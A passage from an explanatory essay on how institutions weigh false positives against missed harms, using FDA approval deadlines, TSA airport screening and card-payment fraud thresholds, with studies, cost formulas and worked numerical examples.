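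The deadlines count only one kind of false positive, the delay of a good drug. The FDA still meets its deadline if it refuses a good drug on the last permitted day. It publishes what share of applications it approves at the first attempt, and the preliminary figures for those filed in 2024 are 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones. As with the appeals against Anthropic's account bans, these percentages can't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

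*PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same review goals. According to *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), an outside assessor would also examine when and why the FDA approves or refuses drugs, partly to help reduce avoidable refusals. Congress still has to pass a new law before the current one expires in September 2027.

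### What faster reviews gained

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Nineteen months is still longer than any of the deadlines, probably in part because a company can correct a refused application and resubmit it, which sets a new deadline. The deadlines may not be the only reason reviews got faster, since the FDA's drug centre also grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which the fees helped fund.

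*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates the benefits and harms of faster access in years of life. It converts the economic gains from earlier sales into an equivalent health benefit of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimates that about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and that later left the market for safety reasons, and it describes this figure as an extreme upper bound. On these figures, the law's benefits were at least three times its harms.

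The upper bound overstates the harm from faster review in one way, because it includes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs, some of which the FDA would have approved anyway. But it also depends on how many people those drugs harmed, and the FDA's database of side effects contains only reported cases. One of the drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller approved in 1999, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, around 19,000 deaths from Vioxx would outweigh even the highest estimate of the law's benefits. A single widely used drug can therefore greatly affect whether the deadlines appear to have done more harm than good. Vioxx doesn't prove that they did,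 because nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept it off the market.

### The dispute over approvals near the deadline

A more direct test is whether the FDA makes worse decisions when time is running out. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or that the FDA added a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, to the label.

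The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approvals near the deadline are the norm rather than a rushed minority.

Carpenter corrected the data that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a 151-page memo in which he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). With counts this small, four or five missing warnings matter a good deal.

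Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with a larger sample and two tests. They first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the law took effect, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such pattern before 1992. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and ten months after 1997, and the peak in approvals moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, and Throckmorton's remark is consistent with this.

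The second test tracked 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the year, and the company's experience.

Even so, the deadline may not be the cause. A drug with a complicated safety record could both take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later. The comparison group weakens this explanation somewhat, because it included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, which should have been among the most complicated. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported more serious faults, namely clear errors in the data and obvious factors missing from the analysis. When they corrected both, the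 link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied informal deadlines instead. It found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that these drugs have significantly more serious side effects, including deaths. A drug's risks don't depend on the time of year, so this result is harder to explain by the difficulty of the application. But regulators still choose which reviews to finish before a holiday, so it isn't conclusive. The result also suggests that abolishing the legal deadlines wouldn't stop regulators from rushing.

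Carpenter and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why a deadline could make decisions worse. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and could cost the FDA money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. Reviewers therefore have a reason to cut short any work the deadline doesn't measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final discussions about label warnings and plans for managing risks suffer most. If so, a rushed review could do harm even if approving the drug was the right decision.

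Congress passed the 1992 law to counter excessive caution, but the law's review goals measured speed, and an agency can get faster without getting better at telling good drugs from bad ones. The FDA says in its performance report that the goals do not cover its continuing work on the safety of drugs already on sale. The fees now help pay for that work, but a member of Congress who read only the on-time percentages would not learn whether drugs approved in the final weeks before a deadline had caused more harm. The FDA could publish the rate of later safety problems beside the on-time figures, with a separate rate for drugs approved close to the deadline. Like the count of interval cancers in breast screening, this measure would take years to become reliable.

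The agreement lets the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, if a company submits major new information during the review. The proposed version would also allow an extension while a company fixes problems that inspectors found at a factory. These extensions give reviewers an alternative to rushing a decision or refusing approval, but they don't apply when reviewers only want more time to think.

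### Decisions in one or two months

In 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a much faster scheme. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months. McGovern (2026) explains in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that a drug had to match one of five national priorities and that a council from several disciplines took part in the review. The FDA also read parts of the application as they arrived, so reviewers had longer with the evidence than the short deadline suggests.

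The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none since Makary left in May 2026. In November, Liu (2026) reported that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), although the US health department says the pilot continues. Experts had repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the winners, according to *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The scheme is too recent for anyone to repeat Carpenter's comparison using the drugs approved under it.

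The 1992 law required faster reviews but also gave the FDA money for more reviewers. The vouchers, by contrast, arrived when the agency was losing staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. With fewer staff, a shorter deadline leaves less time for each application unless other drugs wait longer.

Liu also reports that the FDA appears to have stopped publishing its complete response letters, which tell companies why it has not approved a drug. Outsiders need these letters to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, so withholding them makes the agency's false positives harder to find.

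### Setting the tolerated error by disease

A deadline changes how long the FDA takes, but not how strong the evidence has to be. In the standard trial design, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose setting this chance according to the severity of the disease. Their method looks for the trial design with the lowest expected cost, and a simplified version of that cost is

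P(useless) × α × C_approve + P(works) × β × C_reject

P(useless) is the probability, before the trial, that the drug is useless, and P(works) is the probability that it works. α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. C_approve is the cost of approving a useless drug, and C_reject is the cost of rejecting a working one. This is the cost rule for thresholds applied to a trial, with both costs estimated from American data on the burden of each disease.

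For a trial of a fixed size, lowering the false positive rate (α) raises the false negative rate (β). Suppose a trial with the usual 2.5% limit on false positives would pass a working drug 80% of the time. Out of 100 useless drugs, two or three would pass, and out of 100 working drugs, 20 would fail. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the proposal, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best limit for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because the disease is so deadly and had no existing therapy. With that limit, the same trial would pass about 28 of the useless drugs but fail only one of the working ones.

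In this example, the best limit depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If half of all tested drugs work, 2.5% is the best limit when approving a useless drug is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a working one. The 27.9% limit is best when rejecting a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Weighing the errors that second way seems reasonable for a patient who will otherwise die within months, but not for someone with a mild rash. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same method and found that even 2.5% was too lenient.

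Companies might respond to a looser limit by testing worse drugs. If a useless drug had a 28% chance of approval, a company could profit from trials it would now abandon, and the share of useless drugs among those tested would rise. The calculation would then give a stricter limit. A dying patient who takes a useless drug can also lose money, comfort and the chance to try something else. And α concerns only whether the drug works, so a trial can meet any limit and still be too small to reveal a rare but deadly side effect.

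The FDA does not normally use disease-specific limits. Its guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, would be a natural place to introduce them. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the first design method in the guidance calibrates the trial to the conventional type I error rate, the α in the formula. A company using this method can include earlier evidence, but the tolerated error need not depend on how deadly the disease is.

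## How airport security handles costs that fall on passengers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001 after the September 11 hijackings, screens passengers and bags at American airports. A false positive at a checkpoint usually means a pat-down or bag search that lasts a few minutes, which is minor compared with a needless biopsy. But the agency screened more than 904 million passengers in 2024 (Neavling, *For the First Time Since 2020, Guns Seized at TSA Checkpoints Drop*), and hardly any of them meant harm. If its equipment wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be about 45 million false alarms a year. Passengers bear nearly all of this burden, but each one loses too little to have much reason to fight it, whereas a drug company waiting for approval has enough at stake to do so.

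### What the TSA counts

The TSA's headline measure is the number of forbidden items its officers find. It reported finding 6,678 guns at checkpoints in 2024, about 94% of them loaded, down from 6,737 in 2023 (TSA, 2025). When a journalist asked about its record on its 25th anniversary, the agency pointed to the thousands of items it finds each year, including a knife in a toothpaste tube (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*).

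The number of guns found is a poor measure of how well screening works. The TSA runs a campaign to teach people how to pack guns properly, and if the campaign succeeds, the total falls. The total also leaves out the guns that officers missed. If officers found 90% of the guns passengers carried in 2024, they missed about 740, and if they found 20%, they missed nearly 27,000. Many of the people carrying guns were probably forgetful, not dangerous. When a passenger gives up a forgotten penknife, the search counts as a success even though it prevented no attack.

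The TSA does measure one burden on passengers, the time they spend waiting. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection times* reports that the agency aimed in its early years for an average wait of ten minutes at each airport, and cites research linking longer waits to dissatisfaction with screening. The TSA now aims to keep waits under 30 minutes in ordinary lanes. It also counts complaints, but passengers seldom complain about losing three minutes to a needless search.

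Waiting time is a useful counterweight metric, but it averages the burden across all passengers. The agency can shorten its queues by hiring more officers while its scanners keep flagging the same harmless people. A passenger whose medical device sets off an alarm on every trip barely changes the average.

The TSA does not publish the false positive rate of its body scanners or the number of harmless people its officers search. For the machines that check bags for explosives, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) cites research that put the false alarm rate at almost 30% of bags in the early 2000s. Each machine handled 150 to 200 bags an hour, so it produced roughly 45 to 60 false alarms an hour.

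The agency could easily collect such figures. Officers resolve most alarms within minutes by searching the person or the bag, so they learn which alarms were false even sooner than breast screening staff do. Detailed rates for each machine might help an attacker, but a yearly national total of searches that found nothing would be of very little use to one.

### What undercover tests found

Real attacks are too rare to estimate a detection rate from, so auditors send undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the TSA, runs many of these tests and keeps the results secret, but some have leaked.

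In 2015, TSA officers failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, a detection rate of about 4%, according to ABC News figures repeated by Security Magazine. John Roth, then the DHS Inspector General, said the TSA's own tests had shown similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). Two years later, a source familiar with the next report told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*.

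The TSA has a partial defence of its test results. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* quotes John Pistole, who ran the agency in 2013, telling Congress that testers know its exact procedures and can hide things better than the best terrorists. A test built to expose weaknesses will understate how often officers catch an ordinary passenger with a gun. This defence is weaker for the 2017 tests, because ABC's source said the testers were secretaries and administrative workers, not security experts.

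Official public summaries give no rates. The Inspector General's office found weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures at checkpoints (DHS OIG (2017)), and later in the screening of checked bags (DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022)). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the TSA's own undercover tests in 2019, but the public version of its report, *Aviation Security*, also omits the results. According to Rahmanan, by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved nine weaknesses found in such tests. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, told her that technology and procedures have changed since then and that he would like to see more recent tests.

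Keeping detection rates secret is easier to justify than keeping false positive rates secret, because published detection rates could show attackers where screening is weakest. But without detection rates, passengers can't judge how much safety they get in return for the delay.

### Passengers who drove instead

Some people respond to inconvenient screening by driving instead, which is far more dangerous than flying. Blalock and colleagues tried to measure this effect for the rules that followed September 11. Many people were also afraid to fly after the attacks, so simply comparing passenger numbers before and after would not separate the effect of inconvenience from the effect of fear.

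The researchers compared airports that began screening all checked bags at different times in late 2002. JFK airport in New York, for example, started in October, and Atlanta started around the end of the year. Fear of flying and the economy affected travel from both airports, so if JFK lost more passengers than Atlanta after it began screening, the screening was a likely reason.

Something else, such as building work, could have happened at JFK at the same time. To check for this, the researchers also looked at people who were only changing planes at each airport. These passengers used the same airport and flights, but their bags had already gone through any screening at the airport where they started.

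| Passengers | Change after baggage screening began |
|---|---|
| Starting their trip, all airports | about 6% fewer |
| Starting their trip, 50 busiest airports | about 9% fewer |
| Starting a trip of under 500 miles, 50 busiest airports | about 16% fewer |
| Changing planes | no significant change |

Passenger numbers fell more on short trips, which suggests that many people drove instead. Baggage screening had no significant effect on fares or the number of flights, so neither explains the fall. Replacing private staff with federal staff at passenger checkpoints had little effect on passenger numbers, perhaps because better staffing made up for stricter checks.

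A 6% fall in demand is plausible for a half-hour delay. The researchers valued the average traveller's time at about $25 an hour, so 30 minutes would add $12.50, or 3.8%, to a typical trip that cost $330 in fare and time. Earlier studies suggested that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by at least 1.6%, which gives a fall of about 6%.

The estimate of road deaths is much rougher. Blalock and colleagues calculated that baggage screening prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, each of which would have involved an average of 2.7 flights. Their earlier work had linked every million fewer boardings to 15 more deaths on the roads:

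3.2 million trips × 2.7 boardings × 15 deaths per million boardings ≈ 130 deaths

They report 129 deaths. This probably overstates the deaths in that quarter, because it applies the full drop to every airport, even though more than half of the 50 busiest did not start screening all bags until after 19 November. It is better used as a rough estimate for a quarter in which every airport screens all bags.

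An essay quoted in Schneier's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) puts the toll at 500 or more deaths a year. That is about four times the quarterly estimate, so it appears to be based on the assumption that the effect lasted. Blalock and colleagues expected the effect to fade as airports adapted, and could not measure it beyond the first quarter of 2003.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) gives much higher figures of 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and up to 2,300 in all, but these include people who drove because they were afraid to fly. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005) that people were either afraid to fly or put off by "the security hassles". Only the 2007 study separates the effect of fear from that of security hassles.

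None of these deaths would appear in the TSA's records. A family that loses someone in a car crash is unlikely to connect it with airport queues. Airlines had a clearer reason to object, since the 2007 study estimated that baggage screening lost them about $1.1 billion in that quarter.

By the end of 2003, seven airports had installed machines that scanned bags out of sight after passengers handed them over, so nobody had to wait. The researchers assumed, without testing this separately, that baggage screening at these airports deterred nobody from flying. If they were right, airports could remove most of the harm by moving the machines out of sight, without making the screening less strict.

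### Attacks that never happen

To decide whether such costs are worthwhile, the TSA needs to know how much harm its screening prevents. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, calculate the yearly benefit of a security measure as the number of attacks expected without it, multiplied by the loss from each attack and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Nobody knows the number of attacks, so they work out how many there would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

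break-even attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

One cost-benefit analysis put the cost of body scanners at $1.2 billion a year. It assumed that a successful attack would cost $2 billion to $50 billion and that scanners would remove 5% to 10% of the risk. At the midpoints of these ranges, scanners break even if there would otherwise be about 0.6 successful attacks a year. The analysis's fuller calculation also put the break-even rate at more than one attack every two years, counting only attacks that start from American airports. The country has seen far fewer attempts than that, so on these assumptions the scanners cost more than they are worth. Including the value of passengers' time would raise the break-even rate further.

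The main objection is that the scanners may be the reason there are so few attempts. "It is also difficult to measure deterrence," Price told Rahmanan. If scanners deterred half of all would-be attackers, they would remove at least 50% of the risk, and the break-even rate would fall to about one attack every 11 years. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many attackers the scanners deter, which nobody can observe.

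Price's best evidence comes from the 1970s. The government introduced screening for all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. But screening was not the only change that year. Cuba, where many hijackers had fled, agreed in February to prosecute them or send them back.

Comparing airports, as Blalock and colleagues did, can't show whether security measures prevent rare attacks. A 6% change is easy to see among millions of passengers, but a year without attacks looks the same at an airport with scanners as at one without. An official can therefore defend almost any rule, however useless, by saying it deters attacks. Even if attacks on aircraft did fall, some attackers might have chosen other targets, so the gain in safety would be smaller than it looked.

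Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the term "security theater", gives most of the credit for the absence of another September 11 to reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who now fight back. Price thinks this expects too much of passengers, who may not realise that a hijacking is under way. The absence of another such attack fits both views, so it can't show who is right.

The TSA could at least have published its own estimates. Its classified risk analysis for the scanners, part of *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), stayed secret until April 2024. Harper, Mueller and Stewart argued in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013) that the agency did not need to keep its risk analysis secret. They wrote in response to a public consultation that the TSA held only because a federal court ordered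 it to. The agency issued the final rule, also titled *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), years after the scanners had come into use.

### Trusted travellers and mistaken matches

Screeners can reduce false positives by searching low-risk people less. Under the TSA's PreCheck programme, travellers who pay a fee and pass a background check get lighter screening. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports a fee of about $78 for five years and an average wait of under ten minutes, compared with about 27 minutes for airport waits in general.

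Elkan's threshold rule supports this approach. Suppose the background check makes attackers ten times rarer among members than among other passengers. An alarm for a member is then about ten times less likely to be real, so the TSA can reasonably require stronger grounds before it searches that person. AI companies reason similarly when they relax safeguards for vetted customers.

An attacker with a clean record could join PreCheck, so it is only as safe as its background check. It also leaves the full burden on people who don't pay, almost all of whom are equally harmless. Frequent flyers have the most reason to complain about ordinary screening, but also the most reason to pay to avoid it, so the programme may reduce the pressure to improve the ordinary lanes. The TSA has since extended PreCheck to visitors without tickets. *Have we forgotten the lessons of 9/11?* (Elliott, September 2026)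 describes the scheme, called Gateside, which lets them past checkpoints at 13 airports.

Other passengers have trouble because their details resemble those of someone on a government watchlist. The TSA compares each booking with the list by full name, date of birth and sex. Using date of birth and sex as well as name prevents many mistakes. Suppose 2,000 harmless people share a listed name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. A check by name alone would flag all 2,000, but there is only about a 9% chance that any of them shares the listed date of birth.

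Since 2007, travellers who think the government has confused them with someone else have been able to apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If DHS agrees, it gives them a number to enter when they book, so that the system can tell them apart from the listed person. DHS has said that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the watchlist. Like figures from appeals against account bans, this one covers only people who applied, so it doesn't measure the share of matches that are wrong. People who are really on the list may be less likely to apply, and some applicants were delayed for other reasons.

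A redress number helps people who are mistaken for someone on the list, but it doesn't help someone the government listed by mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. She applied for redress under an earlier scheme and received a letter that did not say whether she was on the list. She learned what had happened only through a lawsuit that lasted until 2014.

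That year, a federal judge in another case ruled that the redress process gave Americans on the no-fly list no meaningful way to contest their listing. Citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can now ask through the programme whether they are on the list, and the government will tell them, but it can still withhold its reasons on security grounds.

### The end of the shoe rule

In December 2001 a passenger on a flight to the United States tried to set off a bomb in his shoe. Screeners then began asking passengers to take off their shoes, and in 2006 the government made this a general requirement, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). PreCheck members have been able to keep their shoes on since 2013. No shoe bombing followed, but this was weak evidence that other passengers could safely do the same, because members had passed a background check.

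Small delays add up to a large cost when many passengers face them. If 600 million passengers a year each lost 30 seconds taking off their shoes, they would lose 5 million hours. Blalock and colleagues value passengers' time at $25 an hour, which would put the cost at $125 million a year.

On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, ended the rule. TSA's announcement, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised shorter waits and greater "hospitality" for travellers. Axios reports that officials also considered the crowds expected for the football World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. Noem said that newer technology and other layers of security made the change safe, and that the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport (Ali, 2025, *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*). The announcement did not estimate how much the risk would change.

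The Inspector General was testing checkpoints undercover at about the same time. On 26 August he sent Noem an urgent letter about his findings, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's letter on Capitol Releases. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators questioned whether the new policy had outpaced the screening technology. Noem later testified that the department had carried out all the report's recommendations, but in March 2026 the Inspector General said his office had received no evidence of this.

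In April, Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring the rule back. She believed Noem had probably ended it without properly consulting the agency, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). Her letter isn't enough to determine whether the old rule was worth the delay, because the detailed test results remain secret and a weakness in screening doesn't show how likely anyone is to exploit it.

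Ending the rule relieved passengers of a burden that the TSA had imposed for 19 years. But the TSA leaders responsible for screening could not weigh that benefit against the new evidence of risk, because DHS had restricted a key finding to 13 people and none of those leaders was among them.

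## How payment companies weigh blocked customers against fraud

A shop that declines a genuine customer's card loses the profit on that sale and perhaps on later ones. Payment companies call this kind of false positive a false decline, and they have a financial reason to keep false declines rare. The TSA, by contrast, doesn't have to pay airline passengers for the time they lose in needless searches. Banks also have much less reason to worry about false positives in their controls against money laundering.

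### How a card payment is scored and declined

When an online shopper clicks "buy", software estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, checks more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under a tenth of a second, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. One is how many cards people have used from the same internet address, because a large number may mean that a thief is testing stolen cards.

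*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft's online business handles payments after scoring them for fraud risk. The system rejects payments with high scores outright. It sends those with low scores to the customer's bank, which can still decline them. Payments in between also go to the bank, and if the bank approves, a human reviewer makes the final decision. The software, the bank and the reviewer can each turn away a genuine customer.

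Fraud that one company misses can also cause false positives at another. Microsoft's data showed that when its system let more fraud through to the banks, the banks became more cautious and declined more genuine payments.

If a fraudulent payment gets through, the cardholder may notice it on a statement and dispute it. The bank then takes the money back from the shop in a chargeback, often after the shop has sent the goods. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that businesses that use Stripe are responsible for the fraudulent payments they accept. They therefore lose money both when they accept a fraudulent payment and when they block a legitimate customer.

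Businesses can also choose the threshold. By default, Stripe has blocked payments that score 75 or more on a scale of 0 to 99, but it is phasing out that rule in favour of three settings, which prioritise protection, prioritise revenue or balance the two. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, a business that changes the setting sees estimates of how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments the business would accept, both based on its last four months of payments. The person changing the threshold therefore sees a counterweight metric when deciding.

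Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* recommends tracking four measures together: the fraud rate, the chargeback rate, the false positive rate and the approval rate (the share of attempted payments that go through). The threshold is probably too strict if the approval rate falls while fraud stays level, and too loose if both rise. Card networks can fine businesses with persistently high chargeback rates, so even in payments some of the outside pressure is to block more.

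Companies also have to count the cost of manual review. The people who check doubtful payments are expensive and make mistakes too. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, rejected too many genuine payments. Reviewing a very small payment can also cost more than the payment is worth. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examined payments made by AI agents, with a median of $0.007. If each review costs a dollar, running the fraud detector on the test payments would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18. The paper suggests reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing single payments.

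### The cost rule in money

Elkan's threshold rule is easy to apply when both errors have a price. Suppose a shop sells an item for $100 that cost it $90, so a good sale earns $10. If the payment is fraudulent, the shop loses the $90 item and pays a $15 dispute fee, a loss of $105. Let p be the probability of fraud. Accepting the payment earns (1 − p) × 10 − p × 105 dollars on average, and declining it earns nothing. The shop should therefore decline when

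p > 10 / (10 + 105) = 8.7%

But a customer whose card the shop wrongly declines may never come back. If the shop also loses $40 of future profit from that person, a false decline costs $50 instead of $10, and the shop should decline only when

p > 50 / (50 + 105) = 32%

If a shop receives 100 payments that each have a 20% chance of being fraudulent, it can expect 80 to be genuine. Accepting them all earns $800 on the genuine payments and loses $2,100 on the fraudulent ones, for a net loss of $1,300. Declining them all loses $3,200 of future profit from the 80 genuine customers. Accepting is better, but a fraud team that answers only for recorded losses would decline all 100, because the $2,100 appears in the accounts as fraud and the $3,200 doesn't appear anywhere.

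Amazon uses a version of this calculation, which Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive for the choice between passing an order and sending it to an investigator. Amazon should pass the order if

p < 1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f)

The price is v, and m and d are the profit margin and the loss from fraud as shares of that price. The cost of an investigation is c, and f is the cost of annoying a genuine customer, such as lost future business or an apology coupon. With a price of $100, a margin of 10%, a fraud loss of 105% and free investigations, the formula gives 8.7% when f is zero and 32% when f is $40, the same results as before.

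The price matters because c and f don't increase with it. If an investigation costs $5 and f stays at $40, Amazon should investigate a $1,000 order once the probability of fraud reaches 12%, a $100 order at 35% and a $20 order only at 75%. Butler and colleagues reject the simpler method of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay the honest customers who spend the most.

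Margins affect the threshold even more. Suppose a software company sells a $100 licence that costs it $5 to supply. With the same $15 fee, a fraudulent sale costs it $20, while a false decline costs it $95, even before counting lost future business. Its threshold is 95/115, or 83%. In *How to evaluate a fraud provider*, Stripe likewise expects software companies with low costs to tolerate more fraud than luxury retailers. In practice, the software company would need a lower threshold, because a high chargeback rate could lead to fines or limits on its card payments.

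The future profit lost to a false decline is the least certain number in these calculations. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) counts each false decline as 13 missed frauds, a weight it attributes to benchmarks from the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association. With that weight, the shop that loses $105 per fraud would have to lose $1,365 per false decline. At $10 profit per order, it would have to lose about 136 future orders from the declined customer, which is implausible for most shops.

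Whether a system is worth using can depend on the weight given to false positives. At the paper's limit on false positives, its system caught 1,141 frauds, missed 2,923 and wrongly flagged 190 genuine payments. With the weight of 13, those 190 mistakes are as bad as 2,470 missed frauds, which is more than the system caught, so blocking nothing would have been better. If the two errors were equally bad, the system would have been well worth using. The paper notes that its limit on false positives and its cost formula lead to different thresholds.

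### Why false declines are hard to count

Stripe reported in about 2023 that its system, Radar, wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about 1 payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

Most companies would struggle to produce a figure like Stripe's because they face the same selective labels problem as lenders and courts. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a declined payment never reaches the point where a cardholder could dispute it, so the company has only its original suspicion to go on. The buyer's next action may not help, since genuine customers and thieves may both try another card or shop elsewhere.

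The missing outcomes also harm the next version of the system. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, described a company that trains a fraud model on nine months of payments and then starts blocking new payments with high scores. A year later it trains a new model in the same way, and the results are much worse. Manapat said the main reason was that the first model had been blocking the payments the second one needed to learn from, although people often assume that fraudsters have changed their methods.

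Published totals for sales lost to false declines deserve caution. Most come from companies that sell fraud detection, which benefit when the problem looks large. Calculating a total also requires estimating how many declined payments were genuine and how many of those customers then paid the same shop with another card, since those sales weren't lost. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) reports that suspected fraud is the second most common reason for declines worldwide, but this doesn't show how often the suspicion was wrong.

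Figures for prevented fraud have a similar weakness. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, said the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to a press release reposted by Verafin. Losses from such fraud were £703.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. These figures suggest that banks stopped about 70% of attempted unauthorised fraud by value. Customers can confirm the losses, but nobody disputes a payment that a bank has stopped. Any genuine payments counted as prevented fraud would make that percentage too high.

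### Letting a random share of declines through

Manapat proposes letting through a small random share of the payments the system would have declined and seeing what happens to them. In his example, a company processes a million payments and declines those scoring above 50. The company estimates its errors in four steps.

1. The system scores every payment as usual. It gives 900,000 a score below 50 and 100,000 a score above 50.
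2. For each payment above 50, the system draws a random number that gives the payment a 5% chance of going through. It releases 5,000 and declines the other 95,000.
3. The company waits about 60 days for cardholders to dispute fraudulent payments. It finds that 4,000 of the released payments were fraudulent and 1,000 were genuine. Among the payments that scored below 50, 10,000 were fraudulent.
4. Because it released 1 in 20, the company counts each released payment as 20.

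| | Scored below 50 | Scored above 50 and released | Estimate for all above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

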